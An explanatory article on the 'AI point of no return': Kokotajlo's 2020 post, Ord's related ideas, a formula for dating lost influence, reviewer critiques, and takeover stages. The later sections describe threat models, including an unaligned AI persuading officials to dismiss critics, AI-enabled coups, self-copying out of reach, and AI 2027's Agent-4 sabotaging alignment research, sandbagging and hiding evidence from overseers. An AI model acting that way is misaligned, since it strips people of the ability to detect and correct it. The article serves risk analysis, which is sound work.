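# The AI point of no return: when it becomes too late to reduce AI risk, and what could bring that about

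## What the AI point of no return is and where the idea came from

The AI point of no return (AI-PONR) is the period in which AI causes a given group of people to lose most of their current ability to reduce AI risk. AI risk here mainly means the risk that AI systems far more capable than people will kill everyone or take permanent control of the world against human wishes. The point of no return comes before AI systems take over, possibly by years. During that time, people who want to prevent a takeover can no longer do much about it, but the world could look fairly normal, with human governments in office and no AI system giving anyone orders.

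Whether a plan is worth starting can depend on which date a planner uses. Suppose, for illustration, that AI systems will take control of the world in 2045 and that the last good chance to stop them will pass in 2038. A research programme that begins in 2032 and needs eight years to produce results will finish in 2040, five years before the takeover but two years after the last good chance to prevent it. The eight years are the programme's lead time. The years up to 2038 are the window, the time left in which interventions keep most of their value. A plan helps only if its lead time fits inside the window.

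### The post of October 2020

People still cite the idea in the form it took in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (Kokotajlo, 2020). Daniel Kokotajlo is an AI forecaster who later worked at OpenAI and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. He posted the piece, about a page long, on the internet forum LessWrong on 21 October 2020. He called the idea obvious but underappreciated, and wrote it down because he kept having to explain it in conversation.

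Many of those conversations were about careers. People who want to work on AI risk often ask how their AI timelines, meaning their forecasts of when very advanced AI will arrive, should affect what they do next. The usual answer was that short timelines count against plans that are slow to produce benefits, because an AI takeover may happen first. Kokotajlo accepted the advice but thought the reason was not quite right. In the obvious sense of the word, a takeover has happened when an AI or group of AIs is firmly in political control of the world and holds a monopoly on violence. It may be too late to reduce AI risk well before then, so someone who counts only the years to a takeover may overestimate how much time a slow plan has to work.

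He therefore defined the date that matters as "the day we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". It might come years before two milestones that forecasters often use: the deployment of superhuman AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can do the whole range of human intellectual work) and a doubling of the world's economic output within four years. Towards the end of the post he gives a looser definition, the date when "we" have significantly less influence over the course of the future than before. The two definitions differ slightly, since a group could keep a good deal of influence over the future and still lose its influence over AI. Readers have also disputed who "we" are and how large the loss has to be. It is safer to think of a period than of a date, because Kokotajlo allowed that influence might decline over several years, and even that the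 loss might have begun years ago.

Some time after publication, Kokotajlo added a correction saying that he should distinguish points of no return caused by AI from those with other causes. A nuclear war or a pandemic could also end a group's ability to reduce AI risk, for instance by wrecking the institutions it hopes to persuade. In discussions of AI timelines or how fast AI will advance, the term should cover only points of no return caused by AI. Someone deciding whether to go to graduate school needs forecasts of both kinds, because either would cut the plan short. The copy of the post on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, lacks the correction.

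In a hypothetical case, if a six-year plan faces a 30 per cent chance that AI closes the window first and, independently, a 5 per cent chance that some other disaster does, its chance of finishing in time is 0.70 × 0.95, or about two in three. New evidence about AI progress should change only the 30 per cent estimate. A forecaster who didn't separate the two risks might treat a bad year for nuclear diplomacy as a reason to expect advanced AI sooner.

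The line is less clear than it looks, though. A pandemic that someone engineers with the help of an AI system is still a pandemic, but it also counts as AI-induced under the definition given at the start, since the loss of influence happens because of AI.

### Ord's advice to look at the time of action

Kokotajlo credited Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, with earlier thinking along these lines, and quoted a few sentences that Ord had spoken seven months before. They come from an interview about Ord's book *The Precipice* in *#72* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an episode of the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. Robert Wiblin had asked how seriously listeners should take Ord's estimate that humanity has a one in six chance of not getting through this century with its potential intact.

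To give such a figure, Ord had to decide when a slow catastrophe counts as having happened. He used the example of climate change, whose effects arrive after a long delay, so humanity could pass the point of no return this century with the worst still to come. Arden Koehler, the other interviewer, restated this as warming becoming so bad that, even if it does not cause extinction now, it might do so in the next few centuries, or might cause a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Ord agreed that this was roughly right. His general rule was to focus on when people can still do something rather than on when the event occurs.

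Ord's clearer example is an asteroid. The critical moment is the last one at which people could have launched a mission to deflect it, begun stockpiling food in time to have enough, or started a programme to develop food substitutes. Each measure has its own deadline. Elsewhere in the interview, Ord says he was surprised to learn, while writing the book, that none of the deflection methods under discussion would work on an asteroid large enough to threaten existential catastrophe. Those methods could therefore never have deflected an asteroid of that size, but people might still have decades to store food. Even in this simple case, when it becomes too late depends on what people are able to do.

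The point of no return is also harder to date for AI than for an asteroid. Astronomers can use an asteroid's orbit to calculate when it would hit, then count backwards to find the deadline. Nobody can do this for an AI takeover, so forecasters have to use judgement to estimate both the event and the deadline. They may still have to choose a plan even if they aren't confident about either.

Ord went furthest in a remark to Wiblin and colleagues that Kokotajlo did not quote. On Ord's definition of existential risk, the catastrophe happens when humanity loses its potential, even if nobody has died yet, and people could go about their lives for decades afterwards. Kokotajlo wrote that his own conclusion was basically what Ord had said. He was right about the direction of the reasoning, but the two describe different losses. Ord means the loss of the potential of humanity as a whole, whereas Kokotajlo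 means a large drop in the influence of the people who are trying to reduce AI risk. Kokotajlo's date could therefore pass without Ord's passing, if those people became powerless but somebody else, or plain luck, still kept the future open.

Influence here means how much a group's feasible actions can change the probability of a good outcome, and Ord's numbers also illustrate this. He put the risk of existential catastrophe this century at about one in three if humanity carries on mostly ignoring the dangers. His estimate of one in six is lower because it allows for the efforts he expected people to make. If humanity made a really serious effort, he thought, it could remove basically all of the risk. By these estimates, humanity's influence is about 33 percentage points, and Ord expected people to use about half of it. At a point of no return, the risk is still high but most of that influence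 is gone, so no feasible effort can lower the risk by much.

These are Ord's subjective estimates, as he took care to say, and they cover every kind of existential risk. AI was the largest item at one in ten, ahead of engineered pandemics at one in thirty, with nuclear war far behind at one in a thousand. It would be a mistake to read the last two figures as the chances of the non-AI points of no return in Kokotajlo's correction. A nuclear war could put a stop to most work on AI risk without destroying humanity's long-term prospects, so the chance of losing influence that way is probably higher than one in a thousand. (It could also set AI development back by years, which would complicate the sum.)

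### The terms behind the argument

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Ord told the Los Angeles Review of Books that extinction is the most striking form, because it would cut off everything later generations might have achieved, but that other outcomes could do the same. He gave the example of a disaster that brings down civilisation and ruins the environment beyond recovery. An AI takeover that left people alive but with no further say in their future would also fit the definition.

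Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals that people want it to. An unaligned system pursues other goals, which is a nuisance if the system is weak but more dangerous if its capabilities (what it is able to do) are greater. Ord reached his one-in-ten estimate of the risk from AI by multiplying two guesses: a 50 per cent chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20 per cent chance that humanity then fails to stay in charge of its future. Alignment work aims to lower the second probability, while proposals to slow AI down mostly aim to lower the first or to allow more time for alignment work.

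Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The comparison is vague but still in use. The summary of *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo co-wrote, predicts that superhuman AI will have a larger impact over the next decade than the industrial revolution had. Forecasters who want a measurable standard often use gross world product (GWP), the world's total economic output in a year. At 3 per cent annual growth, which is near the recent norm, GWP doubles in about 23 years. The four-year doubling in Kokotajlo's post would need growth of about 19 per cent a year. Kokotajlo claimed only that the window might close before growth of that kind, which is a separate question from whether such growth ever comes.

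Takeoff is the transition from AI of limited importance to AI far more capable than people. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the main possibilities with three graphs. With no takeoff, past AI progress doesn't speed up future progress, and the field advances at a constant rate. In a slow takeoff, early AI systems such as the programming model Codex speed up AI research a little, better ones speed it up more, and systems near human level do the vast majority of the work. The late stages therefore go much faster than the early ones. In a fast takeoff, the change is sudden, perhaps because a single key insight takes AI from far below human level to human level or beyond.

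The speed of takeoff affects how much warning people get. In a fast takeoff, the chance to reduce the risk could pass before most people noticed that anything was happening. A slow takeoff would give years of visible signs, but companies and governments would also come to rely on AI during those years. The people trying to reduce the risk might not have more influence by the end of them.

### Candidate triggers and later uses

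A trigger is a development that could make it too late to reduce AI risk, and there are four main candidates. An AI takeover could do this well before it was complete, once nobody could stop the systems that were on course to take control. AI persuasion tools could damage collective epistemology, which is how well a society or community finds out what is true and acts on it, until nobody could get AI companies or governments to take the risk seriously. AI could make weapons of mass destruction cheap enough for small groups to build, and an attack could then destroy the institutions that any plan depends on. Finally, economies and governments could come to depend on AI so heavily that slowing it down became politically impossible, even though no AI system had taken control.

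Kokotajlo's three examples in 2020 covered all of these except the weapons. Ord now works with a similar list. The interview with him in The Generalist's *Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity* sorts AI risk into alignment failures, gradual disempowerment, AI-fuelled coups and AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction. It doesn't list persuasion separately. It adds coups, which matter for the point of no return because a small group that seized power with the help of AI could shut everyone else out of decisions about AI as thoroughly as an AI system could.

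Since 2020 the concept has circulated mostly among forecasters and AI safety researchers on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. By January 2026 about sixty posts and comments on the two forums linked to Kokotajlo's post, counting some that appeared on both. A link shows only that the writer had the post in mind, but the titles give an idea of the subjects. Several concern forecasting, including an update on personal AI timelines and a proposal for an early-warning forecasting centre. Kokotajlo has also stated forecasts as the probability of crossing the AI-PONR within a given number of years. Others concern careers, such as a 2023 post on whether to focus on short or long timelines. Governance work that links to the post covers safety agreements between countries (2023) and a research agenda on AI red lines (2025).

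Use of the term has changed in that time. A September 2022 post was already titled "Replacement for PONR concept", and *AI Timelines and Points of No Return* (2025) split the idea in two. Its hard point of no return comes when AI systems can prevent people from switching them off. Its soft point comes when people could still switch the systems off in theory, but there is no longer enough geopolitical will to do it.

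## Defining whose influence is lost, over what, and by how much

Kokotajlo defined the AI point of no return as the day when "we" lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk. Estimating that date requires deciding who "we" are, which actions that group could take, and how large a loss would count. Two forecasters may name different years only because they made different choices on these points.

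The date of the point of no return depends on whose influence is meant, because a single event can weaken some people and leave others as strong as before. Suppose a leading AI company stops sharing its models with outside researchers. Academics who test those models lose much of their influence within a week. The company's own safety staff lose none, and may gain some if managers now rely on them alone. A government with the legal power to close the company has as much influence as before. Kokotajlo accepts this, and explained in the comments on *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that "we" could be any group, or even one person, whose present influence over the future might shrink drastically.

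The date also depends on what the group can do. In one of the post's examples, a developer has built a superhuman AI system and still keeps it confined, but nobody knows how to align it and rivals will soon have systems of their own. Kokotajlo considers the situation hopeless because there isn't enough time to convince the rivals of the danger, and "we" could oppose their unaligned AI only with another unaligned AI. This may be right for a group that works mainly by persuasion, but a state able and willing to shut down the rivals' data centres could still act.

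How much influence the group has to lose is less clear, because Kokotajlo's wording varies. The post is about people losing the ability to "significantly" reduce risk, while in the comments he writes of influence that becomes "drastically" smaller or "mostly dries up". A loss of 30 per cent could be significant, but influence has mostly dried up only if more than half of it is gone.

### A formula for the date

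These choices fit into a short formula. Call the group G and the class of interventions I, and let t be the time in years from today. G's influence at time t, written V(t), is the most that G could add to the probability of a good outcome by acting then:

V(t) = P(good outcome if G takes its best action in I at time t) − P(good outcome if G takes no action from then on)

Both probabilities assume that G carries on as it does now until time t. Now choose a fraction a between 0 and 1. For group G and interventions I, the AI point of no return is

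T = the first time after which V(t) stays below a × V(0)

provided that AI is the reason for the fall. Ord's estimates put humanity's influence at about 33 percentage points. With a = 0.1, humanity would reach its point of no return once even its best effort could change the odds by no more than about 3 points.

Suppose a group's influence is 100 today, in arbitrary units, and falls to 90, 70, 40, 15 and 5 over the next five years. With a = 0.5, the threshold is 50, and influence drops below it between years 2 and 3. With a = 0.1, the threshold is 10, and influence drops below it between years 4 and 5. The two dates are almost two years apart, although both come from the same forecast.

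The table compares this gradual curve with two other invented curves. The dates are based on the assumptions that influence changes evenly within each year and doesn't recover after year 5.

| Curve | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Date if a = 0.5 | Date if a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 100 | 90 | 70 | 40 | 15 | 5 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Sudden | 100 | 98 | 95 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
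| Dip and recovery | 100 | 40 | 80 | 30 | 8 | 5 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

On the dip-and-recovery curve, influence falls to 40 in year 1 and returns to 80 a year later, perhaps because an AI accident alarmed the public and a government started to listen. Influence can also recover as people learn more about the problem. The formula requires influence to stay below the threshold so that a temporary dip like this one doesn't count as a point of no return.

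The same requirement makes it hard to know when the point has passed. In year 1 the group can observe that its influence has fallen to 40, but not whether it will recover. The claim that it is already too late is therefore partly a forecast. Losses of political will are especially hard to judge, because a government that refuses to act on AI this year may change its mind after the next election.

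The formula needs another condition, because influence also falls when the danger goes away. Suppose the probability of a good outcome is 60 per cent if the group does nothing and 90 per cent if it does its best, so its influence is 30 percentage points. Somebody then finds a reliable way to align AI systems, and the two figures rise to 97 and 99 per cent. The group's influence is now 2 points, less than a tenth of what it was, so the formula would count this as a point of no return even though the world had become nearly safe. To exclude such cases, the definition must require that the risk is still high at time T.

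When the threshold is a fraction of present influence, humanity can also pass its point of no return before a smaller group within it does. Suppose that humanity's influence drops from 33 points to 3, while a small campaign group can change the odds by 1 point both before and after the drop. Humanity has lost about nine-tenths of its influence and has passed its point of no return at a = 0.1. The campaign group has lost none and should carry on, but its members would be wrong to infer from this that the world still had plenty of time. A forecast about the world in general needs a broad group, such as everyone who works on AI risk, while someone choosing a career can reasonably ask about a much narrower one.

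### The falling ball

Each year LessWrong's members vote on which older posts have lasting value. Kokotajlo's post was part of the 2020 Review, and the forum published the voting results in February 2022. The most detailed criticism came from a reviewer who agreed with the post's basic point, that people have to act before an outcome occurs if they want to prevent it, but objected to treating the point of no return as a feature of the world. In the reviewer's view, it belongs to a planner's map, meaning the planner's model of the world and of the available actions. The reviewer called confusing the two the mind projection fallacy, which is mistaking something in your own thinking for a property of the thing you are thinking about.

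The reviewer's example was a 1 kg ball falling to the ground. When it becomes too late to stop the ball depends on what someone has to stop it with. A net that can catch only objects below a certain limit will work until some last moment, and a stronger net will work until a later one.

The reviewer gave the net's limit in units of force, which doesn't quite work. The force of gravity on the ball stays at about 9.8 newtons throughout the fall, so a limit on force would not identify a particular moment. Momentum, which is mass times speed, does grow during the fall. A 1 kg ball dropped from rest gains 9.8 kg·m/s of momentum every second, ignoring air resistance. A net that can stop 19.6 kg·m/s will therefore hold the ball during the first 2 seconds, and one that can stop 29.4 kg·m/s during the first 3.

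If the ball is dropped from 60 metres, it lands after about 3.5 seconds, whatever net anyone has. The landing corresponds to an AI takeover in the obvious sense, and the reviewer did not object to talking about its date. But the date after which nobody can prevent the takeover depends on the net.

The ball's point of no return depends on the net, so it can't be used to decide which net to buy. Decisions about AI can be circular in the same way. A funder might accept a forecast that the window closes in 2032 and reject every plan that would take longer. But the forecaster may have chosen that year with public campaigning in mind, while the funder is considering a plan to develop a way of monitoring data centres, which could still work if it were ready by 2035. The funder needs a deadline for each kind of plan, just as Ord's asteroid had one deadline for deflection and another for storing food.

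A group can also move the deadline through its own work. Buying the stronger net gives the owner another second, and developing a new way to detect or restrain dangerous AI systems might give people another year. The formula is based on the group carrying on as it does now, so a planner considering such an improvement has to redraw the influence curve.

The date for AI depends on the group and its options, but once those are specified, it is a matter of fact. Similarly, once the ball, the height and the net are settled, the weaker net's deadline is 2 seconds, and an observer who believes it is 4 is wrong. The date for AI is uncertain because nobody can calculate how much a treaty or a research result would change the probability of a good outcome.

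Kokotajlo replied that he agreed with all of this, except that the post didn't annoy him as it did the reviewer. He granted that it might have suggested that the point of no return was an objective fact about the world, but said that he had not made that mistake himself and that the post did tie the idea to a "we". The reviewer answered that an author who had fully understood the problem would have written a text that did not invite the criticism. A third person asked whether the post's first sentence had already dealt with the criticism, since it describes the point of no return as the loss of an ability that "we" have.

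Kokotajlo and his defender have the better case about what the post says. Its first sentence includes the word "we", and a reader can see that different groups would have different dates. But the post never says which interventions the group has available, a gap the ball example exposes.

### Whether most of the influence has already gone

The reviewer also argued that, even if a definition named the group and its options, real-world influence is so complicated that there is probably no point of no return that anyone could usefully identify. If people could single out one event as the moment when everything went wrong, that would be surprising and would need explaining. More likely, planners will have a range of causal models, some more detailed than others, and will get different answers from each about what people could have changed. Somebody could record when an AI takeover happened, but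 the reviewer wrote that no single timestamp would capture when it became too late.

The reviewer then argued that anyone who is pessimistic about alignment and expects advanced AI soon, as Kokotajlo does, should think that most of the loss is in the past. In the reviewer's account, some of the chance of a good outcome disappeared when OpenAI launched, and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on alignment. More was lost in the nineteenth century because Charles Babbage, who designed a mechanical computer, and Samuel Butler, who wrote that machines might one day rule over people, were not the same person. Some was even lost in ancient Greece, because the Greeks failed to discover natural selection. The older examples are partly a joke, but they show that a causal history has no obvious place to start.

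Kokotajlo answered that his definition excluded this by design, and admitted that he had not made that clear. He measures the loss against the influence that "we" have now, so the formula compares V(t) with V(0), today's value. Even if the group had far more influence five years ago, its point of no return comes when "what little influence we have left mostly dries up". The post's looser definition allowed the other reading because it compares influence with an unspecified time in the past. Specifying the group also excludes several of the reviewer's examples. Wiener and the Greeks are not among the people trying to reduce AI risk today, so what they failed to do does not count as a loss of that group's influence.

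Measuring from today makes sense for a decision, because nobody can use influence they no longer have, but it makes forecasts from different years hard to compare. On the gradual curve in the table, a planner in year 0 who uses a = 0.5 expects the point of no return at about year 2.7. A planner who makes the same calculation in year 3 starts from an influence of 40, so the threshold is 20 and the date is about year 3.8. In year 4 the date moves to about year 4.75. Each planner finds that the point of no return is still ahead, although under the first planner's threshold it passed before year 3. Forecasts from 2020 and 2026 that each measure from their own year are therefore about different events, and readers can compare them only if both state the year from which they measure the loss.

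The reviewer acknowledged that the post allows for gradual loss, but thought Kokotajlo had treated it as an afterthought. In the reviewer's view, influence is really lost gradually, and a single date can only approximate this. The post's title implies a date, and the reviewer noted that Kokotajlo had elsewhere written of "PONR-inducing tasks", or things an AI system might do to bring about the point of no return, which also suggests an event.

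A single date is a good approximation only if influence falls quickly. On the sudden curve, the dates for a = 0.5 and a = 0.1 are about six months apart, so people with very different standards for "too late" would still roughly agree on when it happened. If influence fell by 5 points a year from 100, it would reach 50 after ten years and 10 after eighteen. The two dates would be eight years apart, so neither would be much use to a planner. The reviewer was right that a sudden fall would need an explanation, but some possible triggers would provide one. If an AI system copied itself to computers that nobody could find, the people trying to control it might lose most of their options in a day. Growing economic dependence on AI would be more likely to produce the slow curve.

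### The defence of the date as a toy model

Another commenter in the same discussion defended the post as a toy model, a deliberate simplification that makes one point clear. The commenter agreed that it makes no sense to treat the point of no return literally as a moment in time. The simplification separates the ability to prevent something from the thing itself, much as Ord did with his asteroid. The commenter also used an asteroid, the one in the film *Armageddon*.

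The defender also pointed out that much depends on which actions count as possible. For the definition to be useful, they must include only actions that the group could find and carry out with the knowledge it has. If every physically possible sequence of keystrokes counts, influence stays high and there is hardly ever a point of no return, because somebody could always happen to type the source code of a friendly AI, one that reliably acts for people's good.

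The defender did not accept that the loss of influence is only in the planner's mind. A superintelligence that had taken control would at first not have understood its situation or how to take power from people, and while it was learning, it would have been uncertain about what people could do to stop it. If it later looked back at how its understanding had developed, it would learn something about what people had been able to plan and when. This might not give a single date, but it would be information about real events.

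The defender argued mainly that to plan in any detail, people need to describe the stages between the present and the final catastrophe, even if only approximately. The reviewer replied that they had no substantive disagreement, but that the author should have labelled the idea as a toy model so that readers did not have to work this out for themselves. Kokotajlo offered to add such a label if the post reached a later stage of the review, though he didn't think his writing had been bad and said most readers already knew that influence is part of how people model the world, not part of the world itself. By early 2026 the post still had no such label.

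The label would have been worth adding, because a planner who takes the threshold literally can make a bad choice. Suppose someone on the gradual curve can either work on AI risk in year 1, when influence is 90, or train until year 4, when it is 15, and then be four times as effective. With a = 0.1, the window is still open in year 4, so the training seems to finish in time. But a year's work would then be worth 4 × 15 = 60, compared with 90 in year 1. If the training made the person eight times as effective, a year's work would be worth 120, and training would be the better choice. A planner who used a = 0.5 would still reject it, because that threshold puts the point of no return before year 3. Anyone with an estimate of the whole curve should use it instead of a single date.

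Kokotajlo did not regard the concept as final either, and it was he who proposed the replacement for it in 2022.

### Three questions to ask about a trigger

The formula can also help to judge whether a particular development would be a point of no return. One can ask whether the development sharply reduces influence, whether the reduction lasts, and whether AI is the cause. These questions follow from the parts of the definition, but they are not from Kokotajlo or his critics.

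If a newly elected government closed its national AI safety institute, the institute's staff would lose much of their influence because they would no longer have access to ministers and AI companies. But the combined influence of everyone working on AI risk worldwide might fall by only a few per cent, far below any reasonable threshold for a point of no return.

Whether the cut lasts depends on how much time remains. The next government could reopen the institute in four years, so if advanced AI is decades away, the closure would be temporary. If AI systems are likely to take control within three years, the closure is effectively permanent, even though nobody meant it to be.

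A forecaster can judge whether AI is the cause by imagining the same events without the AI systems. If the government won because of its tax policy and had always planned to close the institute to save money, AI did not cause the closure. If AI companies had used persuasive AI systems to turn voters against regulation, and the government would otherwise have lost the election, the closure would count as AI-induced. Many real cases would have both kinds of cause, and a forecaster could estimate how much more likely AI had made the closure. Suppose the institute had a 20 per cent chance of closing without the AI campaign and a 50 per cent chance with it. A forecast of the AI point of no return should include only the extra 30 percentage points, and count the original 20 among the non-AI risks to a plan, such as nuclear war and pandemics.

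## Judging when an AI takeover would become too late to prevent

A forecaster can estimate when it becomes too late to prevent an AI takeover by working backwards from the point where AI openly controls the world and asking what people could still have done at each earlier stage.

Kokotajlo outlined several of these stages in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). The latest is the day an advanced unaligned AI builds swarms of microscopic robots. He thought the point of no return would probably come much earlier, perhaps when the developer deploys the system or finishes training it. It could even come years before that, if less advanced AI systems have already sent things off course. His examples suggest two more stages. Before deployment, the developer has to decide that its safety method works, and the developer may be wrong. Earlier still, competition between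 developers determines how much time anyone has to check.

The table gives invented chances of preventing a takeover at each stage. The last column shows the chance of preventing it at that stage or later if every earlier attempt has failed.

| Stage | What would prevent the takeover | Chance at this stage | Chance from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Rival developers agree to slow down | 20% | 65% |
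| Safety method | The developer rejects a flawed method | 30% | 56% |
| End of training | Tests reveal the fault and the developer acts | 30% | 37% |
| Deployment | People withdraw the system in time | 10% | 10% |
| Open AI control | Nothing | 0% | 0% |

The 65 per cent in the first row is 1 − (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9). If the point of no return means losing half of this chance, it comes when the tests at the end of training fail, because the remaining chance then drops from 37 to 10 per cent. If it means losing nine-tenths, it comes when people fail to withdraw the system after deployment.

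These figures assume that the checks are independent, but a developer that trusts a flawed safety method may also use it to design the later tests. If this cuts the chance of success to 5 per cent at the end of training and 2 per cent after deployment, the overall chance is 48 per cent at the start but only 7 per cent once the developer has accepted the flawed method. Most of the overall chance is therefore lost before training ends, while the later tests and deployment are still to come.

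### A dangerous system that is still confined

It could become too late to prevent an AI takeover while the leading developer's AI is still confined. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo imagines that this developer has a superhuman AI in a "box", a computing environment from which it can't act on the outside world. Nobody can align the AI, and rivals are about to build and release their own. He considers the outcome settled at that point, even if the rivals' systems then take years to conquer the world.

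Whether the situation is hopeless depends on how long the leader's lead over its rivals will last, how long the leader needs to find a way to align its system, and how long it needs to persuade the rivals to stop. If alignment and persuasion would each take longer than the lead lasts, the rivals will catch up before either plan can finish.

Suppose the leader finishes its system in January 2030 and its rivals finish theirs in March. If persuading the rivals takes a year, the campaign has to begin by March 2029. If alignment research takes three years, it has to begin by March 2027. The last chance therefore passes in March 2029, ten months before any dangerous system exists to confine, so a developer that finishes its system before warning its rivals will be too late.

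A lead can also disappear suddenly if a rival steals the system. Kokotajlo said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025 that security staff at AI companies assume Chinese intelligence has probably already penetrated the companies and could take what it really wanted.

### Neutralising the opposition

It may become too late to stop an unaligned AI even if it has not conquered anyone. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that such an AI only has to neutralise the people who might stop it, because delay then works in its favour. In 2020 he described those people as a tiny group of researchers and "weirdos" who wrote blog posts. Governments and companies mostly ignored them, so the AI would only have to ensure that this continued.

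In Kokotajlo's example, a developer has used a defective safety method, so its AI is unaligned. Some researchers call for more safeguards, and the AI has to convince the people in charge that the method worked and that these critics are too paranoid. Plenty of respected people will probably be saying so already, so the AI can support them without needing an army or a new argument. Kokotajlo expected persuading the people in charge to be much quicker and easier than transforming the world economy, so the lag between creating such a system and losing the chance to stop it could be short.

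The opposition is larger now than it was in 2020. More than a million people, including the US vice-president, JD Vance, read *AI 2027* in its first few weeks. But an AI system would not have to persuade them all if a handful of executives and officials made the decision. The argument depends more on where those people get their evidence. If they rely on the AI system, or on tests it helped to design, it has a good chance of reassuring them, but independent evidence would make that much harder.

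People might be able to exploit conflicts between unaligned AI systems. Kokotajlo doubted this because all the systems would benefit from silencing people who advocate AI safety. He compared them to the European empires, which fought one another while conquering other peoples. However, one AI system might gain more by exposing a rival than by sparing it. People would still have to believe the accusation, and they might suspect a trick.

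The same thing could happen without an AI that has goals of its own. In Kokotajlo's variant, a major company or government project dismisses AI risk and uses its latest AI tools to win the argument against its critics. The tools might write better briefings or find the weak points in a proposed law. The critics lose their influence even though the tools only do what their owners ask. This loss would count as AI-induced if the critics would otherwise have won.

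### Small groups that seize power with AI

Kokotajlo also mentioned "more sinister scenarios" involving people with AI tools, but considered them less likely. Researchers have since taken them more seriously. *AI-enabled coups* (2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. A coup usually needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. If AI systems could do their work, the plotters would need far fewer people. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that whoever controls all the AIs in future "does not need humans".

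The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* describes how a few executives and security staff at an AI company could secretly alter the document that sets out how the AI should behave, making the AI loyal to them. The AI would continue to profess obedience to the company and the government, which would come to rely on it for everything. In the scenario, nobody goes through with the plan, partly because the potential plotters don't trust one another. By then the company has also adopted an AI whose reasoning people can read, so a secret loyalty would be hard to maintain.

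A successful coup would leave everyone else with little say over AI, so most people working on AI risk would lose their influence even if the AI obeyed the coup's leaders perfectly. It is less clear whether a coup would also make an AI takeover more likely. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* said that a successful coup would be some evidence that alignment was working, because the AI had handed power back to the person who gave the orders. But the commenter also thought that an attempted coup would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power. The plotters would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup, and they could not easily use other people to control it at the same time.

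*Mythos and AI-enabled coups* (2026), a forum post about an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, argues that such models let fewer people carry out coordinated attacks on important digital systems. A small group could then cause disruption at a well-chosen moment instead of using overwhelming force. This makes the first stage of some coups easier, but to govern afterwards, the plotters would still need officials to obey them or AI systems able to replace those officials.

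### The branch point in AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a useful worked case because it splits into two endings at a single decision. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, has built Agent-4, an AI system better at AI research than any person. The company runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking at about 50 times human speed, and relies on it for cybersecurity. DeepCent, a Chinese competitor, is two months behind.

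In September 2027, an older system, Agent-3, finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging alignment research. Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to it, which suggests it had been using some of its ability to do them badly. Other tools show it thinking about deception and AI takeover when it has no reason to. Agent-4 is planning to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to itself, but the evidence is circumstantial, and a committee of ten company and government representatives has to decide what to do. According to 80,000 Hours' video about the scenario, freezing Agent-4 would undo months of progress and drastically slow OpenBrain's work from then on.

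In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but leave the system misaligned. By November it is using Agent-5, which can predict what evidence would alarm the committee and makes sure none appears. China's leader, frightened by his own researchers' case for misalignment, offers major concessions for a treaty to pause AI development, but the US president refuses. The narrator calls December 2027 "probably the last month" in which people had a plausible chance of controlling their future. The AI systems kill almost everyone two and a half years later, in mid-2030.

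A commenter in a forum discussion of hard and soft points of no return defined the point of no return as the moment when even elites can no longer discover that an AI system is misaligned, or can no longer act on the discovery. The commenter placed it in October in this ending, when the committee's vote in effect clears Agent-4. October fits because the committee still has evidence that Agent-4 wanted to hide from it. After the vote, the safety team keeps looking for more evidence, but its roughly ten alignment researchers are working against an increasingly superior adversary.

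The narrator's choice of December is also defensible. Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup that month, but people could probably still switch it off if they tried. December is the answer if every physically available action counts, but counting only actions that the decision-makers have reason to take gives October instead. October is the better answer for the safety team, because the team has already used its best evidence and lost. For the US president, the better answer is probably November, when he could still have accepted China's offer.

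In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicate and brings in several dozen outside researchers. They question isolated copies, which contradict one another because they can't coordinate their answers. These contradictions are enough for OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. It builds Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read, although it speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. Two further versions follow, and by April 2028 Safer-3 has designed Safer-4, which is far more intelligent than any person.

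At that point the alignment team has "just one shot". The AI systems have written most of the safety case and tests, and if Safer-4 is misaligned, nobody will know until it is too late. Some of the team beg for more time, but DeepCent is too close behind. The same commenter placed this ending's point of no return here, on the condition that Safer-3 is misaligned and passes its goals on. In the scenario Safer-3 is aligned, so people survive. But before they can be sure there is no mistake, they have given up most of their ability to correct one. The October vote gave them about six more months to prevent a takeover.

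The commenter also said that if nobody had caught Agent-4, the window would have closed with whichever earlier decision let it become misaligned unnoticed, such as spending too little computing power on checks. The AI Futures Project calculates that if OpenBrain spends 1 per cent of its computing power on monitoring, and the monitor uses a tenth as much computing power as Agent-4, the monitor can check only a tenth of what Agent-4 does. A decision about how much to spend on monitoring could therefore matter as much as the vote. AI 2027 describes it as very plausible that a system like Agent-4 would not be caught.

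AI 2027 is limited as evidence. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people, but its votes are invented, and a 6–4 split is not an estimate of how a real committee would behave. The race ending was written first, and a more hopeful one was added afterwards. The order of events is more useful than the dates. In November 2025 AI Futures Project added a note that 2027 had been its most likely year for AGI and that its median forecasts were somewhat later.

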